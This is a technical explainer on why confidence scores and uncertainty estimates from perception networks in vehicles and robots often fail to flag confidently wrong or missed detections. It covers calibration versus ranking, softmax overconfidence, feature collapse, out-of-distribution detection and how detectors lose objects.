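# Why learned uncertainty estimates miss confidently wrong perception

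## What perception networks report and what their confidence means

Perception is the part of a robot or automated vehicle that turns camera images, laser scans (LiDAR) and other sensor readings into a description of the surroundings, such as a pedestrian eight metres ahead or a wall at the end of the corridor. Neural networks trained on large collections of examples do most of this work. They make mistakes, and many of them attach a confidence score to each output, which estimates how likely the output is to be right. Engineers would like to use this score for safety. A separate check, called the monitor, rejects outputs whose scores are too low while the machine is running, so that the vehicle can brake or hand over to a person.

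Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, cited a fatal crash in May 2016 in which a driver-assistance system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. They argued that the system might have avoided the crash if it had been able to assign high uncertainty to its error. That is plausible, but it assumes that dangerous errors tend to come with low confidence. How often they do has to be measured, and it is easy to misjudge because the most common way of grading confidence scores does not measure how well they pick out errors.

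### Three kinds of network

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a class and a score. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a current detector that returns at most 300 detections per image. Each detection is a row of six numbers: four for the box, one for the class and one for the score. LiDAR detectors also return a list, but their boxes are three-dimensional. If a detector misses an object, the list has no row for it.

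A segmenter assigns every pixel a class, such as road, pavement, car or sky, and gives a probability for each class it was trained on. If a mattress lies in the lane, its pixels still get one of these classes, possibly "road".

A depth network estimates a distance for every pixel. A single image does not determine these distances uniquely, so the network fills in the missing information from what it has learned about the shapes and sizes of objects (Landgraf, Qin and Ulrich, 2025, *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models*). For example, a photograph of a blank wall could show a wall one metre away or five (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *What the Averages Hide*). The simplest depth networks output only the distances, so a monitor has no uncertainty estimate to check.

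Other depth networks output a variance $\hat\sigma^2$ next to each distance $\hat y$. Training then minimises, for each pixel with true distance $y$,

$$\frac{(y-\hat y)^2}{2\hat\sigma^2}+\frac{1}{2}\log\hat\sigma^2 .$$

A large variance shrinks the first term and inflates the second. For a given error, the sum is smallest when the variance equals the squared error, so the network learns to output large variances where it tends to be far off, without hand-labelled uncertainty. *Depth Anything 3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar loss, which multiplies the absolute error by a confidence $c$ and subtracts $\lambda\log c$. This loss is smallest when $c$ equals $\lambda$ divided by the error. In both designs the uncertainty is itself a prediction that reflects how large the errors were on similar-looking training images, and it can be wrong in the same way that the distance can.

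### From raw scores to a threshold

For a network that chooses among classes, the last layer produces one raw score $z_k$ per class, and the softmax function turns these into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j}e^{z_j}} .$$

Suppose the raw scores are 6 for "pedestrian", 2 for "cyclist" and 1 for "traffic sign". Their exponentials are about 403, 7.4 and 2.7, which give probabilities of 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007. The usual confidence score is the largest probability, here 0.976. Segmenters compute these probabilities at every pixel. YOLO detectors instead pass each class score through a sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which treats every class separately, so all the scores at an empty patch of road can be close to zero.

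A monitor accepts an output if its confidence is at least a threshold $\tau$ and otherwise filters it out (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022, *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*). Two rates describe how well a threshold works. The catch rate is the share of errors the monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs it flags. For a car, a false alarm may mean braking on a clear road. Raising the threshold raises both rates.

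Catching more of a detector's misses can mean flagging many more good frames. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes a monitor that reads a LiDAR detector's internal activations instead of its confidence, and flags frames in which the detector has missed a road user. The best version flags 24% of good frames when set to catch half of the frames with misses, 64% when set to catch 90%, and 76% when set to catch 95%.

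AUROC summarizes the whole curve as the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct output. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The monitor in the last paragraph has an AUROC of 0.70. AUROC doesn't account for how rare errors are, and *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) cautions that it can look flattering when correct outputs vastly outnumber wrong ones. If a detector makes 100 errors in 10,000 outputs, a monitor that catches 90% of them at a false-alarm rate of 5% flags 90 errors and 495 correct outputs. Even with rates this good, about five in six of its alarms are false.

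### Calibration and ranking

Calibration asks whether confidence agrees with accuracy on average: of all the detections with a score near 0.7, are about 70% right? The standard measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, give the usual formula. Sort the $N$ outputs into groups $B_s$ by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and average the gaps by group size:

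$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{s}\frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_s)-\mathrm{conf}(B_s)\bigr| .$$

If 1,000 detections score about 0.9 and 850 of them are right, the gap is 0.05. If another 1,000 score about 0.6 and 700 are right, the gap is 0.10, and the ECE over all 2,000 is 0.075.

Detectors need a modified calibration measure, since a box can be partly right. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) evaluates 3D detectors with D-ECE, which compares confidence with precision (the share of reported boxes that match a real object), and with a location-aware variant. In the variant described in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), a group of boxes with confidence 0.9, all on real objects but overlapping them by only 0.7 on average, has a gap of 0.2. Both versions score only reported boxes, so a detector could miss half the pedestrians in a city and still have a D-ECE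 of zero. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) cites Kuzucu and colleagues, who count the neglect of missed objects among the structural faults of the usual evaluation. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) also criticizes such evaluation for ignoring background predictions.

A monitor instead needs the score to rank errors below correct outputs, whatever the absolute values. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023) defines failure prediction this way, as distinguishing wrong outputs from correct ones by their confidence ranking.

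People often treat calibration and ranking as one property, "good uncertainty". A toy example by Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, shows how far they can come apart. Two models give identical labels on 10,000 simulated cases. One reports the true probability $x$ that its label is right, with $x$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. The other reports $0.9+0.1x$, so that it never drops below 0.9 however poor its chances. The ECE is 0.02 for the honest model and 0.45 for the boastful one. The AUROC is 0.82 for both, because the order of the cases is the same. Any rescaling that preserves the order leaves the catch rate available at each false-alarm rate untouched and only moves the threshold. (Note also that a nearly perfect ECE sits here next to a ranking that gets almost one pair in five the wrong way round.)

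The opposite case matters more for safety. Suppose a perfectly calibrated detector produces 10,000 detections, each with a confidence of 0.99. About 100 of them are wrong. If we flag detections whose confidence falls below a threshold, a threshold of 0.99 or lower flags nothing, and a higher one flags all 10,000. No threshold separates the wrong detections from the right ones because every score is the same, so the AUROC is 0.5 even though the ECE is zero.

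A detector that processes ten frames a second, with ten objects in each frame, makes ten thousand detections in 100 seconds. The 100 errors would probably not be separate events, since a detector that gets an object wrong in one frame is likely to get it wrong in the next, but an error that persists for several seconds is hardly more reassuring than several brief ones.

Real detectors produce a range of scores, so a threshold can catch some errors. If we add 500 detections with a confidence of 0.6 to the 10,000, again perfectly calibrated, 200 of the 500 are wrong. A threshold of 0.8 now flags 200 of the 300 errors at a false-alarm rate of about 3%, but accepts the other 100. In general, the expected number of errors accepted at a threshold $\tau$ from a perfectly calibrated detector is the sum of $1-s_i$ over all accepted detections with scores $s_i$. Calibration makes that sum accurate,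 but reducing it takes a more accurate detector or a score that separates errors better. If the detector is overconfident, the real number of errors is larger than the sum.

Jaeger and colleagues conclude that calibration and ranking are independent requirements, and that a monitor that only has to select or reject needs just the ranking, because its cut-off can be chosen on held-out data ("filter only 20% of cases") without interpreting the score as a probability. Real systems also show a mismatch between calibration and ranking, though it is less stark than in the toy cases. In tests of language models on sentiment analysis, *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) reports calibration errors of roughly 3 to 10 percentage points, excluding one tiny subset, and AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.82. Whether recalibration harms ranking is less settled. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) cites a claim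 by Zhu and colleagues that most calibration techniques harm it, but argues that with suitable techniques calibration can help detect failures in certain tasks.

### Where uncertainty comes from

Researchers divide uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input. For example, a figure 150 metres away covers a handful of pixels, and more training data cannot add detail to them. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, as when a delivery robot that has seen very few wheelchairs meets one. More data can remove this uncertainty. On street scenes, Kendall and Gal found aleatoric uncertainty concentrated at the edges of objects and on distant things. Where their network failed to mark out the footpath in one image, epistemic uncertainty rose but aleatoric uncertainty did not. They also note that inputs unlike the training data cannot be identified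 from aleatoric uncertainty alone. The variance that a depth network learns through the loss above is aleatoric. Monte Carlo dropout (running one network several times with randomly disabled units) and deep ensembles (comparing several separately trained networks) try to estimate epistemic uncertainty, while temperature scaling only corrects the average level of confidence.

Epistemic uncertainty matters most under distribution shift, a difference between the data on which a system was trained or calibrated and the data it meets in use. Ovadia and colleagues distinguish inputs that look different but still belong to the known classes (cars in fog, for a detector trained on clear days) from inputs that belong to none of them (a sofa on the motorway). A shift does not always cause an error, and errors also occur without a shift. A detector may work well in snow even if it was never trained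 on it, and it may miss a cyclist on an ordinary sunny street. Jaeger and colleagues criticise much research for testing whether a score can identify unusual inputs when the stated purpose is to identify wrong outputs, which are all that a monitor on a vehicle needs to catch.

### Silent failures

A silent failure is a perception error that comes with no warning. The network either gives a wrong output with high confidence or gives no output, and so no score, where it should have given one.

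*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) counts 31 silent failures of the perception network in 100 difficult driving scenarios, of which an added monitor caught 29. The monitor used rules about detection confidence and its consistency over time, so it could detect, for example, a score that fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames and then recovered. In the two cases it missed, the network had classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a "statue", with high confidence. These numbers are too small to support a rate, but the monitor clearly missed the two cases because the score was high and steady and its rules checked little else.

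When a detector misses an object, it gives no confidence score for that object. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) reserves the term "silent failure" for this form, in which a detector confidently returns an empty result although objects are present. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026) describes the same pattern across robotics, where perception, planning and control all keep running while a false assumption passes through them, and nothing triggers a simple threshold alarm.

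*Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared the lane-detection status on the dashboard with the confidence of a separate vision system and with the driver's steering, using 39,800 seconds of real driving in 13 production car models. The dashboard reported "not detected" in only an estimated 47% of the seconds in which the lane markings were hard to perceive, while the vision system had low confidence in an estimated 80%. No ground truth exists for such seconds, so the estimates rest on a statistical model that assumes the three signals err independently. When the dashboard did not report "not detected" despite the vision system's low confidence, and the driver was not in control, the car's position in the lane varied about 60% more over the next three seconds than when the two signals agreed.

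The catch rate also depends on whether overlooked objects count as errors. In the example with 300 wrong detections, the monitor caught 200 of them, or 67%, at a threshold of 0.8. If the same detector had also overlooked 400 objects, the monitor would have caught 200 of 700 errors, or 29%, with the same scores.

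## Why a single network can be certain and wrong

A confidence threshold catches wrong outputs only when their scores are low. A network can give a wrong output a high score for several unrelated reasons, and fixing one often leaves the others in place.

### Training rewards larger scores

Most classifiers learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the labelled class. With two classes, and a gap $m$ between the raw score of the right class and that of the wrong one, the loss is

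$$\log\left(1+e^{-m}\right).$$

The network classifies an example correctly as soon as the gap $m$ is above zero, but the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. At a gap of 2, the confidence is 0.88 and the loss is 0.127. At a gap of 4, they are 0.982 and 0.018. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, doubling all the weights and offsets of its last layer doubles every gap and lowers the loss without changing any predicted label. It also doubles the gaps on new images, including those the network gets wrong.

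In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that the average confidence of an old five-layer network was close to its accuracy on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, while that of a 110-layer network was well above its accuracy. During one phase of training a 110-layer network, they also found that its test loss got worse while its test error fell from 29% to 27%. An engineer who picks the most accurate version would therefore pick an overconfident one. Greater depth and width and a weaker penalty on large weights were associated with worse calibration, though Guo and colleagues don't claim that these cause it.

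Newer networks are not always overconfident. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the most recent image classifiers of the time, notably those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested three later designs and found them underconfident on images like their training data. One of them, ConvNeXt, labelled 86.2% of images correctly with an expected calibration error of 0.094. Distribution shift still raised confidence relative to accuracy in every design, but because the newer ones started out underconfident, the shift often improved their calibration.

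It is no longer generally true that neural networks are overconfident on average. Average overconfidence was never the main problem for a monitor, because an engineer can adjust the threshold to allow for it. A model that is underconfident on average can still assign 0.99 confidence to a wrong label, and the monitor will miss that error.

### Every input gets a known label

*Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation* (Chan, Uhlemeyer and colleagues, 2022) points out that segmentation networks learn a fixed list of classes but encounter objects outside that list on the road. The softmax probabilities over the list must add up to 1. For an unlisted object, such as a mattress in the lane, the network could in principle spread them evenly, which would give a confidence of 0.05 with 20 classes, but training on known objects alone does not require this.

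The softmax also discards information about how well the image fits any class, because it depends only on the differences between raw scores. In the earlier example, scores of 6, 2 and 1 for three classes gave a confidence of 0.976. Scores of −4, −8 and −9 give the same confidence, although they might mean that the image resembles none of the three.

A network's confidence about an unknown object is close to arbitrary. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) point out that different networks trained on the same data can be confident, unsure or anything in between about the same unfamiliar input. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles. Its confidence averaged 0.95 on new images of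 those classes and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the animals and vehicles also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

Some monitors avoid the softmax and apply a threshold to the largest raw score, which in the example above would drop from 6 to −4. This works if unknown objects produce low raw scores. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, more than 60% of the unfamiliar images also passed, on average across scores based on raw outputs or on probabilities.

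Another idea is to add a class for "none of these", but this class covers objects that resemble its training examples, and nobody can collect examples of every object that might fall off a lorry. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It correctly put bottles and cans into the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes.

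### What happens far from the training data

Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output $\max(0,t)$ for an input $t$. Such a network is piecewise linear. It divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and the raw scores in each region are $f(x)=Vx+a$, where the matrix $V$ and vector $a$ are constant within that region.

Hein and colleagues proved what this implies for inputs far away. Suppose that no region's matrix $V$ has two identical rows, a very mild condition. Then for almost every input $x$ there is a class $k$ such that

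$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty}p_k(\alpha x)=1 .$$

The proof follows the input as $\alpha$ grows and the point $\alpha x$ moves outwards along a straight ray. The regions are convex, so the ray cannot leave one and return to it later. Since there are finitely many, the ray must eventually enter a region that it never leaves. From there on, the raw score of class $k$ is $\alpha\langle v_k,x\rangle+a_k$, where $v_k$ is the $k$-th row of $V$. This is a straight line in $\alpha$, and the class with the steepest line, $k^*$, must win. (Exact ties occur only for exceptional $x$.) Its confidence is

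$$p_{k^*}(\alpha x)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\neq k^*}e^{-\alpha\langle v_{k^*}-v_l,\,x\rangle+a_l-a_{k^*}}} ,$$

and every term in the sum shrinks to zero. With a single rival, equal offsets and a difference in slope of 0.5, the confidence is 0.993 at $\alpha=10$ and 0.99995 at $\alpha=20$. Dividing the raw scores by a constant makes all the lines shallower but leaves the limit at 1, so temperature scaling can't help here.

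Not all classifiers behave like this. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, whose scores are sums of bumps centred on the training examples. Far from any training example, the bumps vanish, so each of the $K$ classes gets a probability of about $1/K$.

The theorem has little bearing on ordinary camera images. Pixel values lie between fixed limits, so no camera can deliver $\alpha x$ for a large $\alpha$, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the result "does not directly apply" to images. A mattress on the road isn't far away in the theorem's sense, because its pixel values are as ordinary as those of the asphalt.

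Their experiments do include inputs in the valid range, but these are noise images. They multiplied random noise images until the network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1 for the CIFAR-10 network and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. They then projected the results back into the valid range, and each of the four networks tested was still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of them. The theorem doesn't imply this measured result.

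Hein and colleagues also retrained the CIFAR-10 network to have low confidence on noise, including the worst variants an optimiser could find. Its average confidence on house numbers fell from 0.80 to 0.26. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like those of CIFAR-10 but show different things, it stayed at 0.76. Repairing the network's behaviour far from the training data thus did not lower its confidence on unknown objects in ordinary-looking photographs.

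The theorem also doesn't cover many current networks, because they contain layer normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, and so are not piecewise linear. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that a single such step anywhere in the network keeps its expected output bounded, however far away the input is. Their proof is for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence on squared error, and small networks behaved the same way in their tests. But bounded raw scores can still produce high confidence. With two classes, a gap of 10 between their scores gives a confidence of 0.99995.

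### Feature collapse

The last layer of a classifier receives only a list of numbers, called features, that the earlier layers have computed from the image. In feature collapse, those layers give a new object the same features as a known one. Any score computed from the features alone, whether a probability, a distance or a density, must then be the same for both objects.

Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it labelled 95% of test images correctly. Telling cats from aeroplanes and trucks doesn't require anything that tells cats from dogs, so when they showed the network dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats. A score based on distance from the training features separated dogs from the known classes barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.537.

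A linear toy model in *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) shows why training produces this. Let each input be $x=ya+s$, where $y$ is a label of $+1$ or $-1$, $a$ is the direction that separates the classes and $s$ is everything else in the image, unrelated to the label. Passing on any part of $s$ increases the penalty on large weights without reducing the training loss, so the best solution keeps only the component along $a$. If a new input differs from the training data by some $\delta$ at right angles to $a$, the features don't change.

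Real networks come close to this when all their training images share one setting, such as satellite photographs or tissue under a microscope. Yang and colleagues examined a network with 2,048 features on eight such datasets. In six of them, the features effectively varied in about as many directions as there were classes. The extreme form is neural collapse, which *MahaVar* (2026) describes as the features of each class converging on that class's average late in training. *MahaVar* uses the resulting geometry to look for unfamiliar inputs. In practice the collapse is rarely complete. On those six datasets, unfamiliar images still varied more outside the class directions than familiar ones in 28 of 30 runs, a difference that a distance score can use.

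Test accuracy does not reveal the problem. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) illustrates this with networks that perform equally well even though one has collapsed features.

One remedy forces the network to preserve distances. If $h(x)$ stands for the features of an input $x$, Mukhoti and colleagues describe the requirement as

$$K_L\,d(x_1,x_2)\;\le\; d_F\bigl(h(x_1),h(x_2)\bigr)\;\le\; K_U\,d(x_1,x_2),$$

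where $d$ and $d_F$ measure distance between inputs and between features. The lower bound forbids collapse, and the upper bound stops tiny changes in the input from throwing the features about. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) builds an uncertainty method on this constraint. The usual way to impose it is to limit the weights in networks that add each block's output to its input. However, *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) objects that the mathematical guarantee doesn't cover the architectures in actual use, and that practitioners get better results with limits too loose for it. What the same paper can prove, under mild conditions, is that the blocks preserve distances between blurred versions of the inputs. That may be little comfort with a small, distant obstacle, which blurring could erase.

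Researchers disagree about whether tight clusters of features are bad in themselves. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that training with a loss that pulls each class's features closer together makes unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) cites work by Harun and colleagues that found the opposite. In its own tests, scores that compare an input with class averages and decision boundaries worked better when features were more tightly clustered, while other scores worked better when they were less so. The disagreement may come partly from which score each group used.

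### Background cues and wrong labels

Training keeps whatever helps to predict the label, whether or not it is relevant to the object, and discards the rest. Suppose that nearly all the pedestrians in a training set stand on pavements. The pavement then counts as evidence for "pedestrian", which makes the network more likely to mistake a post on a pavement for a pedestrian and to miss a person on a motorway. Yang and colleagues note that in varied collections such as ImageNet, cues about the visual setting are entangled with the classes. Confidence based on such a cue is well founded as long as the cue and the object appear together. When the cue appears without the object, the network has no separate signal that its evidence was only the background.

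Wrong training labels cause confident errors more directly, because the cross-entropy loss falls as the network becomes more confident in the given label, even if that label is wrong. If one in ten images of a certain kind has a random wrong label, the calibrated confidence for that kind is about 0.9. But Guo and colleagues point out that large networks can easily fit their whole training set. A network that has memorised every label will have confidence close to 1 in all of them, including the wrong ones.

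Systematic label errors are worse because testing can miss them. For example, a laser scanner pointed at a window may record the distance to the wall behind the glass, and a depth network trained on such data learns that wrong distance. Held-out data from the same scanner contain the same mistake, so the network's errors match the labels and it can look accurate and well calibrated. Recalibrating on those data would only reinforce the error.

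### Unfamiliar and wrong are different properties

Much of the work on these problems tries to detect unfamiliar inputs, assuming this will catch the confident errors. But even a perfect detector can miss most errors. In a hypothetical example, a network produces 10,000 outputs, 500 of them on unfamiliar scenes. It gets 100 of those 500 wrong, and 190 of the other 9,500. A perfect detector flags all 500 outputs on unfamiliar scenes, catching 100 of the 290 errors (34%) but also flagging 400 correct outputs. It misses the other 190 errors because they are on familiar scenes.

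Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, agree with Jaeger and colleagues that a monitor should be judged on how well it detects wrong outputs. They found that very good results at detecting unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety, and that such tests don't identify the monitor that is best at finding errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same standard and adds that networks often get even some of their own training images wrong, although these are familiar by definition. Tests by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier support this distinction between unfamiliar inputs and errors. Simple scores based on the class probabilities were best at finding misclassified images, but on convolutional networks, scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the inputs grew less familiar.

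Li and colleagues argue that the usual scores measure the wrong thing, even when the only goal is to find unfamiliar inputs. A score based on probabilities measures whether the network is unsure which known label to choose. A familiar photograph that shows two known objects makes the network unsure, while an unfamiliar photograph may not. When Li and colleagues compared ImageNet photographs that fit several labels with photographs of unknown classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6. This kind of score also failed to distinguish images of striped textures, which belong to none of the classes, from familiar images.

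A feature-based score measures how far an object's features are from those of the training data. They can be close, as the dogs among the cats show. Chan and colleagues make the related, more general point that any outlier can be moved into the middle of the other data by encoding the data in an equivalent way. Whether an object counts as far away therefore depends on the encoding as well as on the object.

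Li and colleagues argue that more training data doesn't solve the problem. With unlimited data from the known classes, epistemic uncertainty shrinks to zero, even though unknown objects still exist. In a small experiment with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, their estimate of epistemic uncertainty became less useful for finding unfamiliar inputs as the training set grew.

Modeling how common each input is isn't enough either. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar data comes from a normal distribution around 0 and unfamiliar data from one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data rates values as less likely the farther they are from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86 for detecting unfamiliar data. A model that wrongly places the familiar data far to the left rates larger values as less likely and gets 0.92. The second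 model does better because the unfamiliar data happens to lie to the right, which nobody could have known without seeing it.

### Where distances between features do help

By this argument, these scores cannot work in general, but on some shifts they clearly beat the network's own confidence. Mukhoti and colleagues limited the weights to reduce feature collapse, then measured how dense the training features were around those of a new image. For a CIFAR-10 network shown house numbers, this density score had an AUROC of 0.979, against 0.944 for an ordinary network's class probabilities. The gain was smaller for CIFAR-100 images, from 0.894 to 0.913.

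The most common distance score is the Mahalanobis distance. It measures how far an input's features $h$ lie from the nearest class average $\mu_c$, and counts a deviation for more in directions where the training features vary little:

$$\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the features within the classes. It is sensitive to the overall length of the feature vector, and *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that scaling all vectors to the same length first improves detection across architectures and datasets.

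Yang and colleagues recently reported separate results for two kinds of unfamiliar image. Some came from a different domain, such as a satellite photograph given to a network for tissue samples. Others came from the same domain but showed classes left out of training. The table gives the share of familiar images that each score wrongly flags as unfamiliar when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones, averaged over the eight datasets, so lower is better.

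| Score | Different domain | New class, same domain |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 51.3% | 73.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 25.6% | 70.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance after modified training | 13.9% | 59.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance on features of DINOv2 | 1.1% | 81.2% |

DINOv2 is a general-purpose vision network, used here in a small version without further training on the datasets. Its features are almost perfect for detecting a change of domain but worse than the plain softmax for detecting a new class. The modified training makes the classifier predict the parts of DINOv2's features that are unrelated to the known classes, so that it can't discard them.

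Yang and colleagues show that when a network meets a foreign kind of image, using distance instead of confidence to catch it halves the false alarms, meaning familiar images wrongly flagged, and better features can nearly eliminate them. A mattress on a familiar road, filmed by the usual camera, looks more like the cases in the right-hand column. There, switching from confidence to distance reduced false alarms by only three percentage points, and even the best of the four scores flagged more than half of the familiar images. These are classification datasets of tissue, rocks, food and similar subjects, so the percentages won't carry over to driving.

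## Missed objects that carry no confidence score

The scores discussed so far all belong to detections that the network output, so a missed object has none. In most cases, though, the detector scored the right patch of the image, then discarded the patch without outputting its score.

### How an object drops out of the pipeline

*What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) traced missed objects to the components that lost them in two detector designs. Faster R-CNN first selects promising regions of the image and then classifies them, while RetinaNet classifies a dense grid of boxes directly.

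In both designs, a backbone network first turns the pixels into maps of features, and it can lose an object at this stage. If a pedestrian in dark clothes gets the same features as the wall behind, no later component can distinguish the two. Miller and colleagues don't count the backbone as a cause of misses, because it neither locates nor classifies anything, so they would attribute this miss to one of the later components.

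The detector then lays a grid of anchor boxes, in various sizes and shapes, over the feature maps. In Faster R-CNN, a region proposal network gives each anchor an "objectness" score, adjusts its edges to fit any object there, and passes on only the highest-scoring boxes (1,000 for a 640 by 480 pixel image). If none of these boxes covers a cyclist, the classifier never receives the cyclist's features. RetinaNet instead passes on all its anchors, about 163,000 for the same image, so it rarely loses an object at this step.

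Two components then work on each remaining box. One refines the position, and occasionally shifts a well-placed box off the object. The other, a classifier, scores every known class and "background". If no known class reaches a threshold, the detector drops the box, so at a threshold of 0.3 it misses a cyclist with a score of 0.25. The classifier can also give the cyclist a high score for the wrong class, and then the detector reports a box with the wrong label.

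Several boxes usually cover the same object, so a final step called non-maximum suppression removes duplicates. It sorts the boxes of each class by score and deletes any that overlap strongly with a higher-scoring one. If one box fits the cyclist well and scores 0.7, and a strongly overlapping box also takes in part of a parked car but scores 0.8, this step deletes the box that fits better.

### Where the misses occur

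Miller and colleagues counted an object as found if the detector reported a box with the right class, a score of at least 0.3 and an overlap of at least 0.5 with the true box. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. They began with COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with 80 object classes. Faster R-CNN missed 28.8% of the 36,335 objects, and RetinaNet 32.7%. The table shows where the two detectors lost them.

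| Cause of the miss on COCO | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
| No proposed box covered the object | 20.0% | 5.9% |
| Refinement moved the box off the object | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Classifier chose "background" | 58.2% | 77.9% |
| Classifier chose another class | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Duplicate removal deleted the good box | 7.1% | 6.6% |

Larger backbones changed these shares by at most about two percentage points.

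Some of these misses come with a reported box that has a score. Miller and colleagues also sorted the misses with TIDE, an older tool that looks only at the reported boxes. For about half of the misses (47% for Faster R-CNN and 52% for RetinaNet), TIDE found no misplaced or mislabelled box that could account for them. Most of the others came with a poorly placed box. A monitor can read that box's score, and a car might brake for the box despite its poor placement.

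The causes differed on images from robots. In one dataset, a person turned books, bottles and cups in front of a humanoid robot, and the detectors, trained on COCO, missed 37.5% and 48.5% of them. The most common cause was confusion with another class, which accounted for roughly 56% and 64% of the misses. Another dataset came from robots that searched tunnels and caves for nine kinds of object, such as backpacks and fire extinguishers. Faster R-CNN missed 17.2% of the objects and RetinaNet 16.5%. Both detectors had trained on about 28,000 images collected for that task, so the lower miss rates don't show that objects in caves are easy to detect. Of the objects they still missed, the classifier took 83% and 95% for background. On a fourth dataset, of photographs taken in poor light, the miss rates and the mix of causes resembled those on COCO.

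These rates count a missed spoon in the distance the same as a missed person in front of a car. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, propose counting clearly visible pedestrians within braking distance separately. They put that distance at 22 metres for a car at 30 km/h. They also show that the most common test subset for pedestrian detectors can leave out a person standing directly in front of the vehicle. The rates also exclude any missed object that the labels omit. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reviewed samples from four well-known datasets, including COCO, and found that the original labels omitted many more objects than its own corrected labels did.

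### What the reported boxes reveal about the missing ones

If a detector were less confident about everything in a scene where it misses something, a monitor could still use the scores of the detected objects as a warning. Yatbaz and colleagues tested this on a LiDAR detector, using its highest score in each frame to predict whether it had missed a road user in the corridor ahead, with low scores counting as a warning. They report an AUROC of 0.436, which is worse than chance. They suggest this is probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects, which tends to raise the highest score. Averaging the scores over four frames did not help.

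Judging whole frames, as they did, also avoids a counting problem. Calculating a false-alarm rate requires a count of correct outputs, and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* points out that nobody can say how many non-objects an empty image contains.

Safety rules that depend on a detection have the same gap. *RAMS* (2026) describes a system that switches between a small, a medium and a large detector to save computing power. When the current detector finds a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, a safety rule locks the system to a larger detector. On KITTI, a set of driving images, the smallest detector found only 24% of these road users. The rule therefore stayed inactive in about three quarters of the frames where it should have applied.

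### Dropout and ensembles

Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles estimate uncertainty from the disagreement between several outputs. In *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions*, Miller, Nicholson and colleagues (2017) ran a detector with dropout up to 42 times per image. In one example, a single run gave 9 boxes and 42 runs gave 393. They sorted the 393 boxes into 29 groups of boxes that almost coincided, averaged the class scores within each group, and computed the entropy of the average, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes. An object that none of the 42 runs detects belongs to no group, so it has no entropy value.

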